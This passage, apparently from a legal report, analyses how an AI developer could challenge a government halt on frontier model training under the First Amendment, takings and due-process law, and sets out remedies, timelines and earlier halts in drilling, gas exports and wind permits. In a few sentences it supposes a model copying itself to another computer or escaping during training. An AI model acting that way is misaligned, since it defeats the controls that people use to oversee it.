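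Courts disagree about whether a chatbot's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her 14-year-old son's suicide. Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", according to MTSU's First Amendment website, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. A Georgia state court had suggested that such output could be expressive, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that output is speech because otherwise the government could decide what AI may tell people.

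Users' First Amendment rights are the strongest basis for protecting a model's outputs. *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) suggests that, because of these rights, courts may not need to decide whether a developer is "speaking" through text it could not predict. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its authors may have had no First Amendment rights of their own. But users have a weaker claim to the outputs of a model that has not been trained yet, especially while they can still use existing models.

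| Activity | Does the First Amendment cover it? | Likely test if compute triggers the halt | Likely test if the model's answers trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Probably not, apart from some choices about data and behavior | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny at most | Possibly strict scrutiny |
| Publishing weights | Unsettled | Intermediate scrutiny, if covered | Strict scrutiny, if covered |
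| Offering access | Probably, through users' rights | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Producing outputs | Probably, through users' rights | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |

### A halt triggered by compute

The halt in the worked example applies to any training run above a compute threshold, regardless of what the model would output. The government would compare it to the order in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), which closed an adult bookstore because prostitution took place there. The Supreme Court held that the closure did not require First Amendment scrutiny, because the state was punishing conduct that had nothing to do with books.

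The developer's best reply is *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. The developer can argue that compute is to a language model what ink is to a newspaper, so a law that singles out AI training burdens speech. But large training runs also produce models that write software, control machines and break into computer networks, and the government can say it is worried about those abilities.

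Even if the judge accepted the comparison, the halt would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech but unanimously upheld it, even though about 170 million Americans used the app. The law was content-neutral because Congress could justify it by the risk that China would collect users' data. Preventing a catastrophe is at least as important an interest. The developer could object that the threshold also stops harmless models, such as a very large weather model, but intermediate scrutiny does not require the government to choose the least restrictive rule.

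Under *Moody*, a plaintiff that wants a court to strike down a whole statute on First Amendment grounds must show that the statute's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. According to Masnick (2026), the Florida law in *Moody* was still heading for trial in June 2026, five years after a judge first blocked it. A developer would therefore do better to challenge the halt only as it applies to its own training run.

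### A halt triggered by what a model can say or do

A halt triggered by a model's ability to explain how to make a biological weapon would be easier to challenge, because the trigger depends on the content of the model's answers. A trigger based on actions a model can take, such as copying itself to another computer, looks more like a rule about conduct. The two kinds of trigger overlap, since a model acts on a computer by producing text that software carries out.

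The closest current case is xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that create realistic nude images of identifiable people. xAI calls the law an "overbroad, content-based ban". Gizmodo reports that on 4 September 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to claim urgent harm, and called the constitutional issues "complex". Four weeks later the Eighth Circuit paused the law during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026)). The order does not decide the First Amendment question, but it shows that a developer can win quick relief against a limit on outputs.

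A halt could survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as how to petition the United Nations. The Court applied a demanding test but did not require proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help a regulator worried about biological weapons more than one worried about losing control of AI, because some judges may find the risk of losing control too abstract.

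The law in the worked example bases the start of the halt on compute, but the agency may use the model's answers to decide when the halt ends. If one of the two inconclusive evaluations in variant A concerned biological weapons, the developer could argue that the refusal to lift the halt depends on the answers its model might give. It could add that the government should require a filter on dangerous answers before it stops an entire training run. The agency would reply that it does not yet know whether the filter works, which is why it found the evaluation inconclusive.

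The missing deadline could also matter. When a law requires a license to speak, courts generally demand clear standards, a prompt decision and quick access to a judge. Under *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a content-neutral permit scheme needs adequate standards but not all of those safeguards. If a court decided that training is speech and that the agency was judging its content, a law with no deadline and a test as vague as "adequate safeguards" would be at serious risk of being struck down. A developer would have to win both points, and it is doubtful that training counts as speech.

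### Whether a halt takes the developer's property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. A developer owns or leases chips, owns trade secrets, and may have some rights in its weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) doubts that copyright covers weights, because the training process sets their values without direct human authorship. If officials seized chips or weights, the government would probably owe compensation automatically, but a halt leaves the developer in possession of everything and restricts only one use.

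Courts usually judge such restrictions under *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking. The Court considered the rule's economic effect on the owner, how much it interfered with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action.

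Suppose a developer's data centers are worth $10 billion, and renting them out during a six-month halt earns the developer $600 million less than using them for training would have. The loss is 6 percent of the data centers' value. The Supreme Court has found no taking in one case where a rule cut the value of land by 75 percent and in another where the cut was more than 90 percent.

The developer has a stronger argument that the halt upset its expectations if it bought its chips before Congress passed the law. But it invested while legislators were debating restrictions and the technology's own makers were warning of serious risks. The character of the action also favors the government, because a halt is meant to prevent harm and the government does not use the property itself. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court denied compensation to gold-mine owners whose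 mines the government had closed during the Second World War to free workers and equipment for more urgent work.

*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) would make it hard for the developer to avoid *Penn Central* by arguing that the halt temporarily removes all use of a planned training run. In that case, a planning agency had halted construction around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it studied how to protect the water. The Court held 6–3 that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking, partly because automatic compensation would push officials into hasty decisions. It acknowledged that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

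An AI developer would lose more from a long halt than the landowners did, because a lakeside plot stays useful while AI chips become obsolete within a few years. A developer whose chips had no other profitable use could have a serious claim after three years. But most developers could still use their chips to run existing models.

Landlords have had more success against the federal eviction ban. In *Darby Development Co. v. United States* (2024), a federal appeals court let them seek compensation because the ban had forced them to house tenants who were not paying rent, whereas a training halt would not force anyone to accept an occupant.

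Trade secrets would matter if the agency required a developer to disclose its methods before resuming and then published them. xAI made a similar trade-secret claim against a California law on training data (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March 2026 a judge refused to block that law and criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

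A developer that won a takings claim would ordinarily receive compensation, but the halt would remain in place. Courts rarely block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation, and large claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, which awards money. A large enough award might persuade Congress to end the halt.

### What notice and hearing a developer is owed

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a court weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government.

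A halt that covers everyone above a threshold usually requires no individual hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that Denver's property owners had no right to individual hearings before the state raised all their tax valuations. An order against a single developer is different because it rests on facts about that company, which it may be able to correct.

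An agency that acts without a hearing in an emergency must usually offer one soon afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court allowed up to 90 days for a hearing and decision after regulators suspended a bank official charged with a crime. An agency that stopped one developer on 1 March and had not heard its side by June would have a weak case.

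In variant A, the developer faces a general halt and wants permission to resume. It must show a "legitimate claim of entitlement", the standard from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). In *Roth*, a university did not have to give a hearing to a professor whose one-year contract it chose not to renew. The developer would argue that the law entitles it to resume once safeguards are adequate. The agency would answer that a test requiring so much judgment gives the developer only a hope of resuming. The developer could not easily rely on the due-process ruling in Anthropic's favor, because the Northern District of California based that ruling on the stigma of the Pentagon's label and did not decide the property question.

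If the developer has a protected interest, under *Ralls* it would get notice and a chance to reply before the agency refuses permission, but probably not a trial-like hearing. Mark and Scher advise legislators to say exactly when an entitlement begins, and to let licenses expire so that the entitlement is not permanent. A developer that lost its permission halfway through a training run would have a much stronger claim than a new applicant.

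A developer could also argue that the law is too vague. In the California training-data case, the judge rejected a similar argument about the phrase "high-level summary" (The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026)). The argument is even weaker here because, although "adequate safeguards" is vague, a developer can tell from the compute threshold which training runs the law forbids.

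### Ranking the claims

The table ranks the claims by their chance of success in variant A, six months after the halt began.

| Claim | Chance | What a win would bring |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agency refused without showing the developer its evidence | Moderate if the court finds an entitlement, otherwise poor | A chance to respond and a new decision |
| 2. The refusal depends on what the model might say | Low, but the law is unsettled | A new decision on different grounds, or perhaps the end of the licensing scheme |
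| 3. The compute threshold itself restricts speech | Low | The end of the halt, at least for that developer |
| 4. The halt takes property | Very low now, higher after several years | Money |
| 5. The law is too vague, or has no rational basis | Very low | The end of the halt |

The nondelegation claim would also be among the weakest, unless the Supreme Court adopts a stricter test. If a halt named one company and officials had attacked that company's opinions, as they did Anthropic's, retaliation might become its best claim. A company treated worse than similar rivals could also claim a denial of equal protection, but it would have to show that the difference in treatment was irrational, and a worse test result would normally justify it.

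In variant C, where the halt rests on an old statute that never mentions AI, the developer would raise its constitutional claims mainly as a fallback. Judges prefer to avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on the meaning of a statute, and the developer has a strong argument that this statute does not authorize the halt.

Constitutional claims are of almost no use to the public-interest group in variant B. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), county officials failed to protect a boy from his violent father, and the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not generally require the government to protect people from private harm. That holding leaves citizens little basis for arguing that the Constitution requires a halt, although developers can bring constitutional claims against one.

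## What a court can order, and how long it takes

When a developer wins its lawsuit, the judge usually cancels the agency's decision (vacatur) and sends the matter back to the agency (remand), and rarely orders that the developer be allowed to train. Whether training can then resume depends mostly on which decision the court cancelled. An ordinary case can take well over a year, longer than the few months a developer might need to finish a large training run.

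### Vacatur and remand

Vacatur removes a decision's legal effect. Courts have probably vacated tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025). A plaintiff can get vacatur just by proving that the decision was unlawful. To get a permanent injunction, which orders someone to act or stop acting, the plaintiff must also prove that no other remedy would repair the harm and that the order serves the public interest.

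Courts sometimes send a decision back to the agency but leave it in force in the meantime, which is called remand without vacatur. The leading case is *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Cir. 1993). The commission had charged a uranium company annual fees without properly explaining why it exempted universities but not such companies. The court considered how serious the error was, including whether the commission could probably fix it, and how much disruption vacatur would cause. It left the fees in place because the commission might find a good explanation and refunding everyone would have been disruptive. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the practice.

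The table shows what each approach would mean in the worked example.

| Unlawful decision | If the court vacates it | If the court remands without vacating it |
|---|---|---|
| The halt itself | Training may resume | The halt continues while the agency tries to justify it |
| The refusal to lift the halt (variant A) | The halt continues, and the agency must decide the application again | The same in practice |
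| The decision to lift the halt (variant B) | The halt returns | Training continues while the agency tries to justify its decision |

In variant C, where the halt rests on an old statute, a court that found no authority for the halt would almost certainly vacate it. If the agency had the authority but explained the halt badly, *Allied-Signal* would strongly favor leaving the halt in place, because the agency could probably fix the error and vacatur could let a developer finish a dangerous model in the meantime.

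The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, is less willing to leave an unlawful rule in place. In *Texas Medical Association v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), agencies warned that cancelling parts of a rule on surprise medical bills could leave patients unprotected. The court replied that the APA contains no "too-big-to-vacate principle", and that the agencies could soften the effects by temporarily not enforcing some requirements. An AI agency could not protect the public that way after a court cancelled a halt, because declining to enforce a law only loosens restrictions.

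A judge could instead delay the effect of a ruling for a few weeks to give the agency time to prepare a replacement. Even without a delay, the agency might issue a new halt quickly, as the Interior Department did after a court blocked its 2010 drilling moratorium.

The government and a challenger can also jointly ask a court to end a rule. In summer 2026 a federal judge in Texas declared a 2024 Justice Department regulation unlawful at the joint request of Texas and the department, according to the newsletter Executive Functions. A new administration that disliked a halt might settle with a developer in the same way, avoiding public comment and a finding of "adequate safeguards". Supporters could ask to join the case to defend the halt, but they would need standing to appeal without the government.

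### Ordering the agency to grant permission

In *Florida Power & Light Co. v. Lorion* (1985), the Supreme Court wrote that a court should send an inadequately supported decision back to the agency "except in rare circumstances". The main exception is when the law and the record allow only one answer. If all five safety evaluations were clear and the agency had no other objection, a judge might order the agency to let the developer train. In variant A, two evaluations are inconclusive, so the agency still has a judgment to make.

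Courts can also order a specific outcome when an agency keeps refusing for bad reasons. In 2001, campaigners asked the Food and Drug Administration to make emergency contraception available without a prescription. A federal judge in New York found in 2009 that political pressure had distorted the agency's decision, and sent most of it back to the agency to reconsider. The agency refused again. In *Tummino v. Hamburg* (2013), twelve years after the original request, the judge ordered it to remove the age and prescription limits within 30 days. An AI developer would need similar evidence of bad faith to get such an order.

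### Stays and preliminary injunctions

A court can suspend an agency's decision while the case is pending. It can postpone agency action under Section 705 of the APA to prevent "irreparable injury", or it can issue a preliminary injunction. The tests are very similar. The court considers whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether the plaintiff will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how an order would affect everyone else, and what the public interest requires.

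The Supreme Court explained how to apply these factors in two cases. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmentalists wanted limits on the Navy's use of sonar, which can injure whales. The Court held that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. It also found that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the danger to the animals. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), about a man facing deportation to Cameroon, the Court wrote that the first two factors matter most. It added that when the government is the opposing party, harm to the government and the public interest merge into one factor.

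| Factor | Developer asking to suspend the halt (variant C) | Public-interest group asking to restore the halt (variant B) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to win? | Yes, if the old statute gives no clear authority | Probably not, if the agency explained its finding well |
| Irreparable harm? | Lost revenue it cannot recover from the government, and perhaps a lost lead | Deaths would be irreparable, but the group must show they are likely |
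| Effect on others? | The public bears a risk that may be irreversible | The developer loses time and money |
| Public interest? | Lawful government and useful technology, against safety | Safety, against the agency's view that safeguards are adequate |

Courts often say that losing money is not irreparable harm, because a defendant can repay it later. But plaintiffs generally cannot recover lost profits from the federal government, so some courts make an exception. A lost lead is harder to repair, and in a 1998 dispute over generic drugs, the D.C. Circuit accepted that losing a head start over competitors could justify an injunction. Because a general halt also stops American rivals, however, a developer would mainly have to show that foreign companies were catching up.

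A court might refuse a stay even to a developer with irreparable losses, as the D.C. Circuit did to Anthropic in April 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) describes a recent tendency of the Supreme Court to find harm to the government whenever a court blocks its policy. That tendency would also help an agency defend either a halt or a decision to lift one.

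The developer's best answer is the eviction case, *Alabama Association of Realtors* (2021). The Supreme Court accepted that the public had a strong interest in fighting COVID-19, but it wrote that agencies may not "act unlawfully even in pursuit of desirable ends". A judge will give the risks less weight when the agency clearly lacks power than when its power is in doubt.

In a 1986 contract case, Judge Richard Posner expressed the balance as a formula. A court should grant a preliminary injunction if

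P × (harm to the plaintiff without it) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant with it)

where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning the case. Suppose a developer has a 70 percent chance of winning and would lose $600 million by waiting, and count harm to the public as the defendant's harm. The left side is $420 million. If training carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $20 trillion, the expected harm is $2 billion and the right side is $600 million, so the court should refuse. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the right side falls to $60 million and the court should grant the injunction. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart.

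The formula also understates the danger in this kind of case because it discounts the public's risk by the chance that the developer is legally right. A model can be dangerous even if the agency explained its decision badly or used the wrong statute. Most judges weigh the factors without a formula and could give the full risk more weight.

Variant A is harder for the developer than variant C. Suspending the refusal would leave the halt in force, so the developer would need an injunction ordering the agency to let it train. Courts demand a stronger case for an order that changes the existing situation. The developer would also be asking for more at the start of the lawsuit than it could normally get by winning, since a win would only send its application back to the agency.

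The group in variant B must instead show, under *Winter*, that serious harm is likely before the case ends, which is even harder than showing enough risk for standing. It might do better to argue that the training run will make any later ruling useless. A judge who accepted that argument could briefly restore the halt while hearing the case quickly, and might require the group to post a bond to cover the developer's losses. Courts often set small bonds for public-interest groups, but a bond based on a frontier developer's real losses would end most such suits.

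### Whether other developers benefit

In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who did not sue. Several judges had issued such injunctions to block, nationwide, President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship. Six justices held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue an injunction broader than the plaintiffs need for complete relief. An injunction won by one AI developer against a halt would therefore usually cover only that developer.

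The ruling slowed nationwide injunctions but did not stop them. The Congressional Research Service counted 34 cases with such injunctions in roughly the first five months of Trump's second term and 16 new cases in the year after *CASA*. In nearly all of the 16, the courts considered the new limit and decided that complete relief required a nationwide order.

*CASA* expressly left open whether courts may vacate agency rules for everyone. Sohoni (2026) points out that it also left room for class actions and for suits by states and associations. Class actions would be of little use here because few companies train frontier models, and a class must be so large that joining every member as a plaintiff is impracticable. But an association of AI developers could sue on its members' behalf.

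Most courts still treat vacatur as universal. In a hospital association's challenge, one court held that *CASA* does not limit even preliminary relief under the APA to the plaintiffs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief Available Under the APA*. On this view, one developer's successful challenge to a general halt would lift it for every developer, perhaps within weeks.

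The Supreme Court may soon reconsider whether judges can vacate a rule for everyone. The Justice Department has appealed the Fifth Circuit's medical-billing ruling and wants judges to block a rule only for those who sued, according to Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force for years* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts called a similar argument "fairly radical" in 2022 and said that D.C. Circuit judges vacate regulations often. But three justices have expressed doubts about universal vacatur, and *CASA* strengthened the government's case.

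The law professor Aditya Bamzai has observed that if the government wins, it could enforce an unlawful rule for years against everyone who has not sued. That matters most for rules that affect many people who cannot afford to sue. Frontier developers can afford lawyers, and each would file its own suit as soon as one had won. For a halt, the main effect might be that the first developer to win gets a head start of a few weeks, unless courts in other parts of the country disagreed with the first ruling.

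The change could hurt the public-interest group in variant B much more, because a court can exempt one developer from a halt but cannot restore the halt only for people who fear AI. *Vacatur as Complete Relief* (Nachmany, 2025) warns that third parties that a rule does not regulate might get no remedy if courts could only disregard an unlawful rule in individual cases. Justice Kavanaugh has defended universal vacatur for the same reason. The Supreme Court could avoid that result by allowing broader vacatur whenever a plaintiff needs it for complete relief.

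None of this affects a refusal addressed to one company. Even Judge James Ho of the Fifth Circuit, a critic of universal vacatur, wrote in the medical-billing case that vacating an agency's order is "uncontroversial".

### How long review takes

Some statutes send challenges to agency decisions straight to an appeals court. The table shows the median time these cases took from opening to final decision in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C*.

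| Appeals court | Cases decided on the merits | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Circuit | 86 | 17.1 months |
| Second Circuit (New York) | 318 | 21.8 months |
| Fifth Circuit (Texas) | 169 | 8.5 months |
| Ninth Circuit (California) | 1,256 | 13.8 months |
| All circuits except the Federal Circuit | 2,454 | 13.7 months |

The D.C. Circuit's figure is probably the most useful guide, because that court hears many challenges to federal regulation, while immigration cases make up much of the national total. Its cases took a median of 7.0 months to reach the last main brief, 4.2 months from then to oral argument, and 5.7 months from argument to decision. The overall median was 16.6 months a year earlier.

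The halt law in the worked example does not name a court, so a developer would start in a district court and might then face an appeal. The median time from filing in the lower court to the end of the appeal was 33.6 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A*. The median for the appeal itself was 10.2 months. These figures are only a rough guide, because they combine civil and criminal appeals and exclude the many civil cases that nobody appeals.

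Cases vary widely in how long they take. The Texas medical providers sued in November 2022 and got their final ruling from the Fifth Circuit in August 2026, after the full court reheard the case. TikTok's challenge to its ban went through the D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court in just over eight months, because Congress had set a date for the ban and both courts hurried. A court would probably expedite a case about frontier AI too, especially if each side said that delay could cause irreparable harm.

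Requests for interim relief move much faster, but they can stall at the Supreme Court. In February 2026 the government asked the justices to suspend an order that protected Syrians from losing their immigration status. The Court first acted on the request 18 days later, according to Executive Functions. After the president tried to remove Lisa Cook from the Federal Reserve's board, the Court in October 2025 put off its decision on a stay until after oral argument in January. A developer with a favorable order could do a lot of training during such a delay.

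### Three routes in the worked example

Suppose the developer in variant A sues on 8 September, a week after the refusal. The dates below are estimates for a case in which everyone hurries and the developer wins at each stage.

| Route | Main steps | When training could resume |
|---|---|---|
| Interim relief | Judge orders the agency to permit training in early October; an appeals court declines to suspend that order by mid-November | October or November, about eight months after the halt began |
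| Expedited ruling | Judge cancels the refusal in January; agency reconsiders and grants permission in March | March, a year after the halt began |
| Second refusal | Judge cancels the refusal in January; agency refuses again in March; developer sues again and wins in August; agency gives in | October, 19 months after the halt began |

The first route is the fastest but the least likely, because judges would seldom grant such an injunction in variant A. Even if a judge did, an appeals court could suspend the order within a day or two while it considered the government's request for a longer stay.

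The other two routes begin with the same ruling. If the judge found that the agency had misread the law, the agency might have no good ground to refuse again. If the judge found only that the agency had explained its decision badly, the agency could write better reasons within weeks. At the national median pace, a developer that lost in January and appealed would wait until about November for a decision.

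For many developers, reapplying to the agency would be quicker than going to court. Repeating two inconclusive evaluations might take a month or two, and clear results would support a new application. A developer could do this while its lawsuit continued, but the new application could give the agency a reason to ask the judge to wait.

In variant C, where the developer attacks the halt itself, a win in January would let it resume immediately, unless a higher court intervened.

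### Mootness and finished training runs

A federal court can decide a case only while its ruling could still affect the parties. If the agency lifts the halt during the lawsuit, the developer's case will usually become moot and the court will dismiss it. The case can also become moot if the agency issues a new refusal to lift the halt that replaces the old one, and the developer would then have to challenge the new reasons.

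An agency cannot always avoid a ruling by reversing its decision. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed a man from the No Fly List after he sued, but the Supreme Court let his case continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list. A developer could likewise argue that its case should continue if the agency granted it permission just before an embarrassing ruling but kept the power to withdraw that permission.

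Mootness can also erase an earlier win. When a case becomes moot on its way to the Supreme Court, the justices often cancel the lower court's judgment, as the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) did in January in a dispute between Tennessee and the federal health department. If a developer won a ruling against a halt and the agency then lifted the halt for its own reasons, the parties might have to argue the same legal question again at the next halt. That would depend partly on who made the case moot, because courts are less willing to cancel a judgment for a losing party that deliberately ended the dispute.

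In variant B, the developer could make the group's case moot by finishing its training run. The halt law covers training, so restoring the halt would not stop the developer from using a completed model. The case could continue if the developer planned another run under the same permission.

The same thing could happen in variant C. Suppose a judge suspends the halt in October based on a quick prediction about the law, the developer trains a model by January, and an appeals court rules for the agency the following autumn. The agency could then enforce the halt again, but the October order would already have allowed the model to be built.

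A government could try to have the model deleted. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement that required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial-recognition models it had built with users' photos. But the halt law in the worked example gives the agency no power to order deletion. Deletion also works only if nobody has copied the weights, and it cannot erase what the developer's staff learned or undo anything the model has already done.

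Courts sometimes leave an unlawful decision in place because people have already acted on it. In *Sugar Cane Growers Cooperative v. Veneman* (2002), the D.C. Circuit held that the Agriculture Department should have taken public comment before giving farmers surplus sugar in return for destroying crops. The court did not cancel the program, because the farmers had already plowed the crops under. A developer that had spent most of its budget on a training run would ask the court to leave the decision in place for the same reason. The group challenging the decision would reply that an unfinished run is different, because stopping it still prevents the harm.

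Judges have good reason to be cautious about interim orders that allow training, because its effects may be irreversible, while a developer that waits can still train later. But delay can also do permanent harm. A company may never regain its lead, and patients may die before a useful medical discovery arrives. A judge can reduce the conflict by attaching conditions, such as letting the developer prepare data and run smaller tests, or train on an isolated network without releasing the model. These conditions would help most if the danger came from release, and much less if the agency feared that the model could escape during training. A judge who took that fear seriously would do better to keep the halt in place and decide the case quickly.

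## What happened when earlier halts went to court

Companies and states have persuaded federal judges to block several halts in other industries, but winning in court did not always restart the work. Developers of half-built offshore wind farms resumed construction soon after they won. Oil companies won a ruling 25 days after the government stopped deepwater drilling in 2010, yet waited about ten months to drill. Whether work restarted quickly depended largely on whether a company still needed a permit and whether the agency quickly replaced the blocked order.

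### The 2010 drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began a spill that lasted almost three months. President Obama gave the Interior Department 30 days to recommend safety measures. On 28 May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month moratorium that stopped work on 33 wells and suspended new permits for drilling in more than 500 feet of water.

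Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supply drilling rigs, sued on 7 June, and about 40 companies eventually took part. Environmental groups joined the case to defend the moratorium. On 22 June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked it, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Feldman 2010).

Judge Martin Feldman accepted that many of Interior's safety proposals were sensible, but could not connect them to such a broad ban. Interior's safety report discussed the dangers of drilling below 1,000 feet, while the moratorium began at 500. The report did not analyze the 33 wells, and most of the rigs had passed an inspection after the explosion. Interior also had not considered stopping only the rigs that failed to meet new standards. The report implied that outside engineers had endorsed its recommendations, although several of them opposed a blanket moratorium.

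Feldman asked whether all airplanes are a danger because one was. Regulators do sometimes ground every aircraft of one model before they fully understand a crash, which weakens his comparison. An agency that halts all frontier AI after an accident with one developer's model would still face Feldman's objection, and would need to explain what the other models have in common with the one that failed.

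Salazar announced on the day of the ruling that a new moratorium was coming. Six days later, Interior officials repeated this to industry representatives, one of whom took it as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On 8 July the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend Feldman's order because the government had not shown that drilling was likely to resume during the appeal, according to ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010).

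On 12 July, Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued a second with the same scope. Interior gave fuller reasons for it and cited 618 new documents totaling more than 6,000 pages. Feldman doubted that the documents had shaped the decision, but Hornbeck's suit did not cover the new moratorium. Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, a few weeks before it was due to expire, which effectively ended the case.

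In February 2011 Feldman held Interior in contempt for its response to the injunction, and he later awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. The Fifth Circuit reversed the contempt ruling in 2012 and revised its opinion in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (Southwick 2013). The majority reasoned that Feldman had blocked only the May moratorium and had not forbidden a new one, even an identical one. They called Hornbeck's victory "fleeting". Judge Elrod dissented, warning that the decision could encourage litigants to find creative ways around court orders.

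Hornbeck had also argued that Interior had no power to stop all drilling for six months, but Feldman never decided that point. If he had blocked the moratorium on that ground, Southwick wrote, "this would be a very different case". An AI developer that can plausibly challenge the agency's power should therefore press for a ruling on it, even if the agency's reasons look easier to attack. The developer could also ask for an injunction that expressly covers a replacement halt, but a judge might hesitate to grant one because agencies are normally allowed to try again with better reasons.

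### Ensco and the missing permits

Drilling did not restart when the moratorium ended, because companies still needed permits for individual wells. Before the spill, the government took about two weeks to process an application. After October 2010, it approved no deepwater permits for more than four months.

Ensco, which rents out drilling rigs, sued over the delay. On 17 February 2011, in *Ensco Offshore Co. v. Salazar*, Judge Feldman of the Eastern District of Louisiana ordered the agency to approve or deny five permit applications within 30 days. Congress had set no deadline for these permits, so Feldman used the 30-day limit it had set for approving exploration plans, an earlier stage of the same process. He also noted that permits had once taken half that time. The agency argued that its staff were overstretched and that new safety rules took time to apply. Feldman was unconvinced, partly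 because the agency did not seem to be processing any of the applications that the moratorium had covered.

Eleven days later, the agency approved its first deepwater permit since the explosion, for a well belonging to Noble Energy. In the Eastern District of Louisiana's later *Ensco* ruling (2011), Feldman wrote that the government had begun to issue permits "plainly because of this lawsuit". But the agency's director, quoted in a press release from BOEMRE (2011), said the "one simple reason" for the approval was that Noble had shown it could drill safely and contain a blowout. Noble had arranged access to equipment for capping a leaking well.

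Both had an interest in their own version. The timing suggests that the lawsuit added pressure. But Noble's well was not among the five that Feldman's order covered, and by 10 May the agency had approved none of them. The court may have affected when the agency began to allow drilling, but the agency seems to have kept control over which companies could drill.

The Fifth Circuit suspended the 30-day order in March without explanation, according to JURIST's *Fifth Circuit gives government more time to decide on offshore drilling permits* (2011). In May, Feldman made a similar order permanent for six applications. Ensco settled in June, when the government agreed to act on specific applications within 30 days, and Feldman cancelled the permanent order at both sides' request (Eastern District of Louisiana, *Ensco Offshore Company v. Salazar*). Noble Energy (2011) had expected to resume drilling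 in late March, ten months after the first moratorium began.

A developer waiting for an answer under the halt law in the worked example would have less to support its case than Ensco did, because that law contains no deadline that a judge could borrow and the agency would have no history of deciding such applications in two weeks.

### The pause on gas exports

On 26 January 2024 the Biden administration paused decisions on new exports of liquefied natural gas to countries that have no free-trade agreement with the United States. The Energy Department wanted time to update its studies of how exports affect prices and the climate. Companies that already had approval could keep exporting.

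Louisiana and 15 other states sued in March. On 1 July, in *Louisiana v. Biden*, Judge James Cain suspended the pause. The Natural Gas Act requires the department to approve exports unless it finds them inconsistent with the public interest, and Cain concluded that the department probably could not stop deciding applications while it studied the question. The department had also failed to explain why its position had changed since a year earlier, when it rejected environmental groups' request for tighter limits on new approvals.

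Cain did not order the department to approve any particular project. On 31 August the department granted a five-year permit to a project off Mexico's coast that liquefies American gas. It did not approve exports from a new terminal in the United States until 14 February 2025, after President Trump had taken office and ended the pause. The government had appealed Cain's ruling, but the change of president ended the dispute before the appeal was decided. The 2024 election probably did more to restart approvals than the states' win in court.

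The burden of proof in *Louisiana v. Biden* is the reverse of the one in the worked example. Under the Natural Gas Act, the department must approve an application unless it finds a reason to refuse, so a pause for more study conflicts with the law's presumption of approval. A developer could cite the case against an agency that refused to consider applications at all, but it would be harder to use against an agency that had considered an application and found the evidence inconclusive.

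### The general freeze on wind permits

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop approving wind projects until they had reviewed how the government permits them. A coalition of states led by New York sued in May. On 8 December, Judge Patti Saris of the federal district court in Massachusetts cancelled the pause, holding that it violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

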